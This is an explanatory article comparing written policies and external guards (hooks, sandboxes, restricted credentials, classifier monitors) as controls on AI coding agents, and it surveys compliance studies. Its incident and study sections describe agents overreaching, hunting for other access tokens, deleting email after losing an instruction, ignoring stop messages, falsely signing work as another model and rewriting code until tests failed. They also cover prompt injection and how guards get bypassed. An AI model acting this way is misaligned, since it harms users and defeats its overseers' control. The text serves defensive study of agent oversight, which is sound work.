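# Written policies and external guards as controls on AI agents

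## What written policies and guards are

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, reading the results and calling more tools until it has finished. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can run shell commands, edit files and access databases and web services, often on the machine of the developer who started them. Some of these actions do irreversible damage, so the people who deploy agents set rules for them.

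A written policy is a rule that developers write in ordinary language and give to the model. It may go into a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation), a published specification of how the model should behave, or a rules file, which is a text file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the code repository. A guard is a software check outside the model that examines an action and can block it. A written policy has an effect only if the model follows it, whereas a guard works whatever the model has produced, provided that the action passes through the guard and the guard recognises it.

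### The agent loop

A language model on its own produces only text. The program around it, the harness, loads the instructions, runs the tools and returns the results. In Anthropic's product, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives nearly the same one for Claude Code:

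1. The harness assembles a prompt from the standing instructions, the descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and the user's request. This text is the model's context. Apart from what training has left in its weights, the model has nothing else to go on.
2. The model generates a response, which is either a message to the user or a tool call, a structured request to run a command, touch a file or use a service.
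3. The harness runs the tool call.
4. The harness appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again.
5. The loop ends when the model responds without a tool call.

For example, an agent asked to fix the failing tests in one file might run the tests and get three failures, read two files, edit one of them, run the tests again and report success. Larger jobs involve a series of dozens of tool calls, and each call can run without anyone checking it first.

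A written policy acts at step 2, through the model. The harness puts the rule into the context, where its only effect is to make some tool calls more likely and others less likely. In Codex, according to Bolin, the user's instructions enter the prompt as items in the same list as the request itself. Each item has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. Codex also sends the model a prose description of its sandbox, the limits that the operating system places on what a command can reach. The same restriction therefore exists both as text in the context and as a limit on the running process.

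A guard acts between steps 2 and 3, when the action is still only a request and the harness can drop it. Claude Code offers a hook at this point, a place in the cycle where a user's own script runs automatically. If the script blocks the request, the harness returns the refusal to the model in place of a result, and the agent typically tries another approach or reports that it could not go on. Sandboxes and access rights apply slightly later, while the command is running, but they are also outside the model. According to Anthropic's documentation on permissions, instructions in a prompt or rules file shape what Claude attempts but do not change what Claude Code allows.

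### One rule in four forms

An example of a written policy is the rule "do not delete production data without approval". Production data are the live records that a business and its customers depend on, as opposed to test copies.

The simplest written policy is that sentence as a line in a rules file. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes such a file as context, "not enforced configuration", and advises writing instructions concrete enough to verify. A better line would name the production database and the person who can approve. But even the vague version can cover cases its author never thought of. For example, a model can work out that restoring last month's backup over a live database destroys data.

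A command guard inspects the command itself. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* includes a short script that takes the command out of the tool call and searches it for "drop table", the database instruction that removes an entire table. If the script finds those words, it exits with a code that blocks the call and sends the model a message explaining why. A version for the running example would look for deletions aimed at the production server. It could keep the "without approval" condition, because a hook can also return "ask", which leaves the decision to the user. But the script compares text and lacks the model's grasp of meaning, so a deletion in a form that its author did not list goes through.

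A file guard limits which files or folders the agent may change. Anthropic's sample blocks edits to a short list of paths, including the `.env` file where developers commonly keep passwords and keys. A file guard helps protect production data if the data are files the agent can reach, such as a folder of backups. If the database runs on another server, the guard can at most protect the configuration that points to it. The sample also covers only the agent's editing tools, and Anthropic notes that shell commands can still change the protected files. The University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code explains that the agent can reach the same files through its built-in file tools or the shell, and a control on one does not automatically cover the other.

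The last form is a credential that lacks the right to delete. The agent logs in to the database with an account that can read records and add new ones, and the database server refuses everything else, however the command is phrased. The account can't make exceptions for approved deletions, so a person with wider rights must carry them out. Whoever sets it up must also withhold the right to overwrite, since the agent could otherwise destroy a record by blanking it. The restriction holds only as long as the agent has no access to a credential with wider rights. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens.

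Software companies use the word "policy" for both kinds of control. Under the label "managed policy", Anthropic lets an organisation's administrators install a CLAUDE.md file, which is prose, for every user. Administrators can also install managed settings that block particular commands, and the harness enforces those regardless of what the model does. From here on, "policy" means prose addressed to the agent's model. "Policy as code", meaning machine-readable rules that a program evaluates, is a guard. So is a second model that decides whether to allow an action, known as a classifier guard. Its instructions may be prose, but they are addressed to the second model, and its refusal binds the agent even if the agent disagrees.

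### Why an agent does harm

The threat model that Anthropic published with auto mode, a classifier guard for Claude Code, lists four reasons for a dangerous action.

The first cause is overreach, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour. The agent understands the goal but takes a step towards it that the user would not have approved. For example, it drops a production table that is blocking a migration (a change to a database's structure). The second is an honest mistake, in which the agent misjudges how far an action reaches, for example by deleting a database it took for a test copy. The third is prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in a file, web page or tool result, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. The fourth is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice at the time, though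 it evaluates each model for it.

Anthropic's log of its own incidents includes an agent that deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and one that attempted migrations against a production database. The company attributes all three to overreach. Because these are a few cases that one company chose to describe, they can't be used to estimate how often each cause occurs. They do show that an agent can threaten production data even when no attacker is present and the agent has no hostile aim.

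How well a written policy works depends heavily on the cause of the harmful action. A clear rule has a fair chance of preventing overreach, because the agent is already trying to serve the user and can learn something from the rule about what the user wants. The same rule does little to prevent an honest mistake, since an agent that mistakes the production database for a test copy can follow the rule faithfully and still delete the data. During a prompt injection, the rule competes with hostile text in the same context, and a misaligned model may have a reason to disregard it. A guard on the action can work the same way in all these cases, because it compares the server's address with a list, and the address is the same whatever led the agent to it. Lecture slides from UT Austin make this point about sandboxes, whose limits "hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing".

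### Miss rate and false block rate

Any control over actions can err in two ways. Its miss rate is the share of forbidden actions it lets through. Its false block rate is the share of permitted actions it refuses.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 tool calls in a week, of which 20 are forbidden and 980 are permitted. A guard blocks 17 of the forbidden calls and lets 3 through, so its miss rate is 3/20, or 15%. It also blocks 49 of the permitted calls, so its false block rate is 49/980, or 5%. Of the guard's 66 blocks, 49 are therefore mistaken, or about three in four. When forbidden calls are rare, even a modest false block rate can mean that most blocks are mistaken, because it applies to a much larger number of calls.

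Neither rate means much alone, because a guard can bring its miss rate to zero by refusing everything, or its false block rate to zero by allowing everything. Anthropic reports that its auto mode had a false block rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and a miss rate of 17% on 52 real cases of overreach. The system's faster first stage had a miss rate of only 6.6% on its own, but it blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls. The 17% is uncertain because about nine misses in 52 cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

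Written policies also have a miss rate, but it is harder to measure than a guard's. A guard leaves a record of each call it examined, but when an agent follows a written rule, the forbidden action never appears. An observer cannot tell whether the rule prevented the action or the agent would never have tried it. Measuring the effect of a rule requires running the same tasks with and without it.

### The reference monitor

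Computer security has had a standard for enforcement mechanisms since Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972). The study was written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Existing defences kept outsiders off the machine, but no one had solved the problem of a malicious user who was authorised to use the system and could write and run programs on it. An agent with a shell is in much the same position, whether or not it is malicious.

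Anderson's answer was the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use another program, a file or a device, this mechanism checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user is allowed to do. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and the permitted operations in the cells. In the running example, the agent's row would have "read" but not "delete" in the production database's column. The mechanism must meet three conditions.

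- It must always be invoked. If some program runs with the check suspended, that program becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same conditions.
- It must be tamper-proof. A check that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it decides correctly in every case. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, equates this with being capable of proof.

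Anderson judged that no commercial system of the day met these conditions. His example was a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check switched off, even while working on a user's behalf. Even if the operating system itself counted as the mechanism, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. It was also not safe from tampering, since several teams had already broken in.

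A written rule in a model's context meets none of the three conditions. It is present at each step of the loop, but it isn't invoked, because no component compares the tool call with the rule before the harness runs the call. The rule may not even stay in the context. When a long session fills the context, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that important details can disappear. The rule isn't tamper-proof either. Text from web pages and tool results enters the same context and can contradict it, and a project's rules file is an ordinary file in the repository that the agent is there to edit. The rule also fails the condition of size. The one in the example is a short sentence, but the mechanism that turns it into behaviour is the whole model, which has billions of parameters and which nobody can test completely. Anthropic notes that if two rules in the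 files conflict, Claude may pick one arbitrarily.

A guard outside the model is not necessarily a reference monitor either. Bolin points out that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from MCP servers, services that a user connects through a common protocol, have to enforce their own limits, so the sandbox is not always invoked. Anthropic says its command rules cover the form in which Claude usually writes a command and are not a security boundary around the program. A classifier guard fails the size condition for the same reason a written policy does. The restricted database credential comes closest to being a reference monitor. The database server checks every statement from the account, the agent cannot change its own rights, and the list of rights is short enough to read in a minute, but the server software that enforces it is much too large to meet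 Anderson's size condition.

The standard also doesn't cover which actions should be permitted. A reference monitor enforces a list that an outside authority has drawn up, and Anderson took that list as given. If the list lets an agent delete things because it sometimes has good reason to, a perfect monitor will still let it delete the production data when it overreaches. In most of the misses Anthropic examined in auto mode, the classifier correctly recognised the dangerous action but misjudged whether something the user had said amounted to approval.

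## How a written policy reaches an agent and how often it is followed

A written policy can govern a model in two ways. The model's developer can train it on the text, which changes the weights before anyone deploys an agent. Or someone can put the text into the context, where the model reads it again in every session.

### Training on a published specification

Anthropic and OpenAI train their models to follow documents that they publish, a constitution for Claude and the Model Spec respectively. Each describes in ordinary language how the model should behave and whose instructions should prevail when they conflict. The model does not need to consult the document while it works, because the company has already used the text to write and grade training examples. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic described in 2022, a model answers a request, criticises its answer against a written principle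 and rewrites it. Anthropic trains the model on the rewritten answers, then has a model compare pairs of answers by the same principles and trains the model further to favour the preferred kind. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI described in 2024, the training examples show a model reasoning from the text of a safety specification. OpenAI leaves that text out of the prompt, so the model has to learn to recall it.

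A rule a model learned in training does not have to be loaded into its context and cannot drop out of a long session. But the rule has to be general, because the same weights serve every customer. A company cannot, for example, add a line about its own database to Anthropic's constitution. Nobody can tell from the weights whether the model learned to follow a particular sentence.

Models also learn in training to give a system prompt more weight than a web page, but it is unclear how well this works. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) cites one paper that proposed training models to follow such an order of priority and another that found these orders unreliable. In the second paper, models responded more to signs of authority or expertise in the text than to its formal rank.

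### Loading and order of precedence

Rules about a particular company or project usually reach an agent through its context. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) lists six sources of instructions in a coding agent's context: the harness's built-in instructions, the system prompt, tool descriptions, descriptions of skills (reusable instructions for one kind of job), project files such as CLAUDE.md, and the user's request. Different people write these instructions. For example, the developer of a database tool writes its description without knowing which databases customers will connect it to.

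One repository can hold several rules files. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* describes how Codex finds and combines them. The harness starts at the project's root folder and moves down to the folder where the user is working. In each folder it takes at most one file, looking first for AGENTS.override.md, then AGENTS.md, then any other names the user has configured. It joins the files from the root down and stops adding more once the total reaches 32 KiB, roughly 5,000 words, unless the user raises the limit. The files closest to the user's working folder are therefore the first to be left out. A long file at the root can keep out a short one in the database folder, even if the short one contains the rule about production data.

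Claude Code also loads files from the broadest to the most specific. *How Claude Code Memory Works* lists them in order as the organisation's managed file, the user's personal file, the project's shared file and a private file for one person's work on that project. Files in subfolders load later, when the agent's work touches those folders. According to Anthropic, a CLAUDE.md can also import other files, in chains up to four steps deep. The version of Claude Code in McMillan's experiments read AGENTS.md only if CLAUDE.md imported it. An unofficial guide, claude.nagdy.me, describes newer versions that read AGENTS.md when a project has no CLAUDE.md. An update to the harness can therefore change which rules an agent receives, even if the repository stays the same.

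OpenAI writes that later files override earlier ones because they come later in the combined prompt. However, both versions stay in the context, and the model settles the conflict. Huang and colleagues tested what happens when contradictory rules come from different places. In a pilot of 916 runs with nine models and four pairs of rules, they ran each pair both ways round and recorded which rule the agent followed. Rules in system prompts, project files and user requests tied for first place, followed by those in tool descriptions and then those in skill descriptions. The user's request comes last in the prompt, so it would have won outright if position decided the outcome. The ranking held for the pooled results but for only six of the nine models individually, so it is a tendency at best. It suggests that the rule about production data belongs in the system prompt or the rules file rather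 than in the database tool's description.

### What survives a long session

When the harness summarises a long session, whether a rule stays in full depends on where it came from. According to *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025), the system prompt continues to apply, and the harness restores the CLAUDE.md in the project's root folder from disk, along with project-wide rules and Claude's own notes. A rules file in a subfolder, or a rule that applies only to certain paths, is summarised with the rest of the conversation and returns in full only when the agent next works on a file that triggers it. Anthropic advises moving any rule that must last into the root file. The harness also restores skills, but it cuts off the ends of long ones and drops the oldest if together they take up too much room.

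Suppose the rule about production data is in a CLAUDE.md file in the database folder. After the summary, the agent can run a delete command from the shell without opening any file in that folder, and so without reloading the full rule. A rule that the user typed during the conversation, such as "leave the test server alone today", is not in a file, so it lasts only if the summary includes it.

### What prose can do that a fixed rule cannot

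Developers keep writing rules in prose despite these weaknesses, partly because prose can state a rule's purpose, which helps a model recognise cases the author did not list. Suppose the line about production data continues "because we must be able to restore any customer's account". If an agent shortens how long the company keeps backups, a guard that looks for delete commands will not detect the change. But the change defeats the purpose of the rule, and a model can work that out from the sentence.

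A written policy can also require the agent to do something. A guard examines the calls an agent makes, so it has nothing to examine when the agent fails to report that a migration went wrong. At most, it can block a later step until an earlier one has happened. Developers often require actions. In *ANCHOR*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) collected the rules that developers give coding agents in practice. Their categories include reproducing a bug before fixing it, running particular tests and reporting which commands the agent ran. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, rules required an action or a minimum more than three times as often as they set a prohibition or a maximum.

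### One rule under controlled conditions

McMillan measured how often an agent follows a single trivial rule. The rules file required Claude Code to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`, and gave an internal audit system as the reason. A program checked the finished code and counted a function as compliant if it began with exactly that comment. Without the rules file, the comment appeared in none of 1,669 functions, so its appearance in other runs is an effect of the rule.

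Across 1,650 sessions and 16,050 functions, McMillan varied four things that developers argue about when they write rules files. In the main tests, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one codebase, none of them made a detectable difference:

- **Length.** Compliance was between 60.0% and 67.7% for files of 25 to 500 lines.
- **Position.** It was between 61.8% and 67.7% whether the rule stood at the top, in the middle or at the end of a 250-line file.
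- **Number of files.** It was between 61.7% and 68.2% with one to four files.
- **Contradiction.** It was 64.1% when a second file told the agent not to put such comments inside functions, and 63.7% when the second file did not mention the matter.

A further statistical analysis favoured "no effect" by about ten to one for length and about twenty to one for contradiction. The evidence on position and number of files is weaker, and a real difference of up to about six percentage points could have gone undetected. Results might also differ for files of several thousand lines.

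The task mattered far more. Sonnet added the comment to 84.4% of functions when it built a button component and to 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall during a session. The odds of compliance (the chance that the agent complies divided by the chance that it does not) fell by an average of 5.6% with each further function. At that rate, an agent that starts at 80% compliance (odds of 4 to 1) would be at about 69% ten functions later (odds of 4 × 0.944¹⁰, or about 2.25 to 1).

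The decline varied by task. The odds of the agent adding the comment fell by 17% per function when it built an analytics page, but there was no overall decline when it added a login system. About two thirds of the sessions contained at least one omission, and in those the first typically came at the fourth function. The agent still added the comment to 55% of the functions after its first omission, so it does not seem to have forgotten the rule permanently. In the tenth or so of sessions where the agent explicitly mentioned the rule, it still left the comment out of 28% of the functions. McMillan noticed the decline while analysing the data and had not set out to test it, so it needs replication. Each session also consisted of a single request, so the experiment cannot show what happens over many turns or after a summary.

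With the same rules file, Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 54.9% of functions, compared with 67.7% for the less capable Sonnet. The newer Opus 4.7 complied in 82.0%, but it ran on a different version of the harness with different reasoning settings, and a quarter of its runs produced a question and no code.

### Rules files in real repositories

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, gave up this degree of control to study the rules that developers actually write. They collected 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that Copilot, Claude Code and Codex had made in 268 GitHub repositories, along with the rules file in force at each commit. A language model extracted the individual instructions and selected those that were explicit, actionable and possible to check from the files. "Run the linter" fails the last condition because the finished code doesn't show whether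 the agent ran it. Another model wrote a checking script for each remaining instruction. The study counted an instruction as followed in a commit if its script returned yes when given the files from before and after the change.

Of 14,902 candidate instructions, 2,053 had an accepted script and at least one commit to check. Their average compliance rate was 59.8%, but the agents followed 54.4% of them in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and only 8.3% in some but not all.

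The evidence for such a clean split is weaker than it looks. A quarter of the instructions had exactly one relevant commit, so their rate could only be 0% or 100%. Small samples don't fully explain the split, since 86% of the instructions with at least five relevant commits were still at one extreme or the other. Errors in the scripts are a bigger problem. When one of the researchers checked 94 scripts by hand, only 67 correctly tested for what the instruction required. The most common fault was to take an example from the rules file, such as a particular file name, and require exactly that. A script with this fault can fail every commit and put its instruction in the "never" group whatever the agent did. Many other scripts return yes when they find nothing relevant to check, which pushes instructions towards "always". Voria and colleagues filtered out irrelevant commits to limit the second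 problem and acknowledge errors in both directions. Agents probably do ignore some rules consistently, but it is unclear how much of the 37.3% is due to the agents.

The study also has no comparison runs without the rules file. An agent therefore gets credit for following a rule even when it would have done the same thing without it, such as using a naming style that nearly all programmers in the language already use. Copilot averaged 66.0%, Claude Code 52.2% and Codex 51.2%, but the differences are hard to interpret because each agent worked in different repositories under different rules.

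### Many rules at once

Huang and colleagues tried to distinguish agents following a rule from agents doing what they would have done anyway. They wrote 60 coding jobs, each with several rounds of user requests, and spread 25 to 35 rules per job over the system prompt, the tool and skill descriptions, the project files and the user's messages. Twelve models each did every job three times. To find the default behavior, the researchers had nine models do the jobs with the rule left out. They gave a rule a label such as "against the default" if at least five of the nine models agreed. Where they lacked this evidence, they used labels assigned by other means.

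The models satisfied between 72.1% and 85.9% of the rules that applied, and between 66.1% and 78.6% of those that go against the default. Every model did worse on rules against the default than it did overall, by 5.8 points on average. These rules supplied about half of the verdicts in the overall figure, so the gap between them and the remaining rules was larger, at about 12 points.

A language model took part in 86.8% of the verdicts. When Huang and colleagues replaced it with another model for a sample of 116 verdicts, the two judges agreed on 62.1%, not far above chance. The absolute percentages therefore depend heavily on the judge. The gap is better supported because it also appeared for every model tested in the verdicts that programs reached without a language model.

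Zhu and colleagues measured how often an agent gets everything right on 358 tasks from 23 repositories. They put about eight rules into each task instruction, and some of the rules were linked, for example by a requirement that one step precede another. Programs and a language model checked both the code and the record of the agent's actions. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.8 in the Cline harness, met 70.1% of the individual rules but passed every check in only 19.0% of the tasks.

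The low figure for whole tasks is largely due to the number of checks. An average task had nearly ten, counting the relations, and Opus passed 69.0% of checks overall. If it had passed each check independently at that rate, it would have passed every check in an average task only about 3% of the time. Its actual score of 19.0% suggests that failures cluster in certain tasks, though tasks with short checklists also raise the figure. The strict score is also slightly unfair, because when two rules conflict and the instruction states which has priority, an agent that correctly breaks the lower-priority rule still fails the task.

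Compliance varied with the kind of rule. Across seven models in two harnesses, it averaged 41.0% for rules about reporting and 50.1% for rules about workflow, compared with 66.6% for limits on what the agent may change. Agents therefore most often omit some of the acts that developers can require only in prose, especially reporting. Huang and colleagues found a much smaller difference between kinds of rule, with agents failing 23.8% of those that required an action or a minimum and 20.8% of those that set a prohibition or a maximum. Compliance also varied with the harness. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 67.9% of the checks in one harness and 62.9% in the other, although it completed nearly the same share of tasks in both.

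### Rules that tell the agent to stop

Zhu and colleagues left out rules that would prevent an agent from completing its task. Yang, He and Zhou (2026) tested such rules in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*. Many open-source projects have adopted rules to cope with the large volume of AI-written code. Yang and colleagues took 106 issues, mostly simple bugs, from 49 of these projects and gave them to four agents. They checked each run against one of four kinds of rule. If a project bans AI contributions, the agent should refuse. In the other projects, it must disclose that an AI wrote the code, verify the change by running specified checks, or leave a step to a human, such as opening the pull request (the formal proposal of a change). A refusal counted only if the agent gave the project's policy as its reason, because an agent may also deliver nothing when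 it cannot solve the problem.

The agents first worked without help. In a second condition, the researchers quoted the relevant clause in AGENTS.md, a file the harness loads. They also sent agents that had broken the rule one message naming the clause and asking for a correction. The table gives the range of compliance across the four agents. The last column counts both the runs that complied without help and those that the agents corrected after the message.

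| Rule | Without help | Clause quoted | After the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Disclose | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Verify | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Hand over | 0% | no estimate | 0–33% |

Agents working without help opened the file containing the rule in only 12 of 347 runs. Projects often keep the rule in a contributing guide or a separate policy file that the harness does not load. The agent had not opened the file in 242 of the 248 violations in those 347 runs. The zeros in the first column therefore reflect agents failing to find the rule at least as much as failing to obey it.

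More troublingly, agents rarely refused even after they had been shown the rule. With the ban quoted word for word in AGENTS.md, they refused in 3 of 116 runs, all by GPT-5.5. The paper's abstract therefore slightly overstates the result when it claims that agents never refused under any condition. When the message asked agents to withdraw a banned contribution, they did so in 13 of 117 cases, and GPT-5.5 in none of its 30. The samples are small, especially for handing over, where each agent had nine or ten valid runs. Zero out of nine is compatible with a true rate of up to 34%.

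The refusal test has another weakness. The researchers counted a finished change with a description as a submission, although nobody submitted anything to the real projects. An agent might reasonably prepare the change and let the user decide whether to submit it. That would not explain why, in most cases, the agents kept their work even after a message asked them to withdraw it.

Compliance improved much more for rules that add a step. Quoting the clause raised disclosure for three of the four agents. It had little effect on verification, but nearly every agent ran the checks after the message. However, GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes falsely signed their work as Claude, which a check only for the presence of a disclosure would have missed.

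Agents do obey some kinds of prohibition. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, they obeyed about 79% of the prohibitions and upper limits, and in those by Zhu and colleagues they did comparatively well at confining their changes. An agent can obey a rule against touching a certain folder and still finish the job, but it can obey a ban on AI contributions only by not doing the job. Yang and colleagues suspect that training rewards agents for completing tasks and never for stopping, which is one of several possible causes of violations. An agent can usually obey the rule about production data and carry on, but if it must delete such data to finish a migration, obeying means stopping to ask for approval.

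### Why the percentages cannot be compared

The 59.8% from real repositories and the 85.9% for the best model in *Harness-IF* measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that agents behave better in tests.

| Study | Where the rule stood | What counted as compliance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McMillan | CLAUDE.md | The function begins with a set comment | 60–68% of functions for Sonnet 4.6, depending on the file |
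| Voria and colleagues | Real projects' rules files | A generated script accepts the commit | 59.8%, averaged over instructions |
| Yang and colleagues | Mostly files the agent had to find | The agent refuses, discloses truthfully, runs a check or hands over | 0–92% of runs without help |
| Zhu and colleagues | The task instruction | The code or the record of actions satisfies the rule | 70.1% of rules and 19.0% of whole tasks for the best agent |
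| Huang and colleagues | Five places in the context | A program or model finds that the run satisfied the rule | 72.1–85.9% of verdicts |

The measured compliance rate can change greatly with what researchers count. An agent that follows nine of its ten rules in every task scores 90% if they count rules and 0% if they count tasks without a violation. The studies also differ in how hard the rules were, whether the agent had them in its context, how much of the score came from things the agent would have done without them, and how reliable the judge was. Comparisons within one study, such as McMillan's between short and long files, avoid most of these problems.

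Most of the rules also have little to do with safety. McMillan's rule concerns a comment. Half of the observable instructions that Voria and colleagues extracted were about implementation details, and 1.5% were about security. Only 18 security instructions reached the final analysis, and agents followed them 58.6% of the time on average. In *ANCHOR*, 49 of 2,836 rules concern security and dangerous operations. Agents followed these comparatively often, at 68.7%, but Zhu and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from so few rules.

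An agent may be more careful with production data than with comments, because its training also discourages destructive acts. But it may also overlook a rule that applies only once in a thousand tool calls. McMillan does not settle whether the results carry over to more demanding rules. Experiments that compare policies with guards, such as PolicyGym, provide more direct evidence on that question.

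## Why agents break written policies

The right remedy for a broken rule depends on why the agent broke it, which compliance rates don't show. Sometimes the rule is missing from the agent's context when it acts, is out of date, or conflicts with the task or another rule. In other cases, the model doesn't recognise that the rule applies, or it gives more weight to text that contradicts the rule.

### The agent never reads the rule

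Many rules are in files that the harness does not load. Yang and colleagues collected 455 rules about AI contributions from 102 open-source communities, some of which split their policy between several files. In llama.cpp, a program for running language models locally, AGENTS.md covers refusing work and handing steps to a human, but the rules on disclosure and verification are in the contributing guide and the pull request template, so an agent that reads only AGENTS.md misses them.

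Agents rarely look for rules outside the files that the harness loads, and a reminder that such rules exist helps only some of them. Yang and colleagues added a sentence to AGENTS.md requiring contributions to comply with the repository's AI policy, without saying what the policy was. Disclosure rose from 40% to 60% of runs for GPT-5.5 and from 17% to 31% for GPT-5.3-Codex, stayed at 37% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and fell from 23% to 14% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When AGENTS.md quoted the disclosure rule, Sonnet's rate rose to 77%. Each figure rests on about 30 runs, so the smaller changes may be noise, but Sonnet's jump suggests that its earlier failures to disclose came mostly from not seeing the rule rather than rejecting it. Putting the full rule in a file that the harness loads is therefore safer than putting a pointer there.

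### A summary leaves the rule out

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent she ran on a Mac mini, had started deleting her email without permission. She had tried the same workflow on a test inbox for weeks without trouble, according to Goldman (2026) in *Fortune*. In a post reproduced on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, Yue said she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to". Her real inbox was so large that the harness had to summarise the conversation, and by her account the instruction was lost when it did. She sent three messages between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. telling the agent to stop, but it carried on and she had to run to the computer to end it.

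Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. The cause is also less certain than many retellings suggest, because it is Yue's own diagnosis. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find but might have missed one, and that she had not worked that part out. The loss of the first instruction also cannot explain why the agent ignored the later messages.

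Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Yue's explanation in *Lost in Context Compaction* by recreating the situation. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens (roughly 75,000 words), the harness replaced it with a summary. A scripted message then told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletions. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the summary, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

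The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted email in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the rule (37%). Summaries that keep the rule may also be better in other ways, so this comparison does not prove that the missing rule caused the deletions. In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues started again from the same summaries and mailboxes but repeated the rule in the message telling the agent to continue. The number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13, so the lost rule explains much of the problem but not all. In one session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional email and spam.

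Summaries of an agent's conversation are more likely to lose a prohibition than a description of the work. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 requirements before a summary. The summaries dropped 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. The exact figures are uncertain because a language model judged what was lost. It put the overall loss at 19%, while a second model put it at 24.5%. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. It can continue without knowing what it must not touch. The agent can also recover a forgotten feature from the files it has already written, but a prohibition the user typed may exist only in the conversation.

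The losses accumulate because the harness builds each new summary on the last one. In another experiment by Salle and colleagues, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary was missing about one of the three rules and the tenth was missing about two, even though the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints. But cheating in these runs began before the first summary, so the lost rules cannot explain how it started.

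One remedy is to store the rules separately from the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any standing constraint into a list, which the harness attached to the summary. In all three kinds of conversation they tested, this raised the share of surviving constraints from 12% or less (averaged over several ways of shortening the context) to more than 90%.

### The rule is out of date

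An agent can also go wrong by following a rule that no longer fits the project. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the rules file specified one convention and the existing code consistently used another. For example, the file might require `print` for reporting messages when every existing module used a logging library. Claude Code and Codex each added a feature to every project twice, and a script checked which convention the new code followed. The agents followed the outdated file in 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) and the existing code in 4.2%.

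Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs, but in those runs it still followed the file in 86.2% of its choices. Codex mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs. In 20 runs it rewrote the existing code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of them.

Xu and Wu attribute this behaviour to the way each source reaches the model. The harness delivers the rules file as an instruction and the code as a tool result. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool results, so that text hidden in a web page cannot take control of an agent. The same ranking would lead an agent to follow an outdated instruction even when the code contradicts it. To test this, they added a sentence to the user's personal rules file telling the agent to follow the existing code wherever the documentation disagreed with it. The agents then followed the code in 91.4%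 of choices and never rewrote it. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since a clear instruction on how to settle the conflict would probably help whatever the cause.

The extra sentence also helps only when the code is right, as it always was in these projects. If a team has just updated the file to ban a dangerous function that its older code still uses, an agent following the extra sentence would copy the outdated code.

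Results were less uniform with outdated lines from real projects. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) tested three lines that had been correct until the code moved. Agents used an outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs and an outdated procedure for adding a component in about two thirds. They never went to an outdated code location, because their tasks did not require it. The agents still fixed the bugs they had been given in nearly every run, though sometimes without a proper check. In 19 of 40 runs with the outdated test command, Claude Sonnet 5.5's first check ran no tests. The agents usually worked around the wrong path within a few calls, but none corrected the rules file, so the next session would start with the same mistake.

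A wrong path in a policy produces an error that an agent can notice, but an outdated server name may not. If the rule about production data names a server that the company has since replaced, an agent could follow the rule exactly and still delete live records on the new server.

### The rule conflicts with the task or another rule

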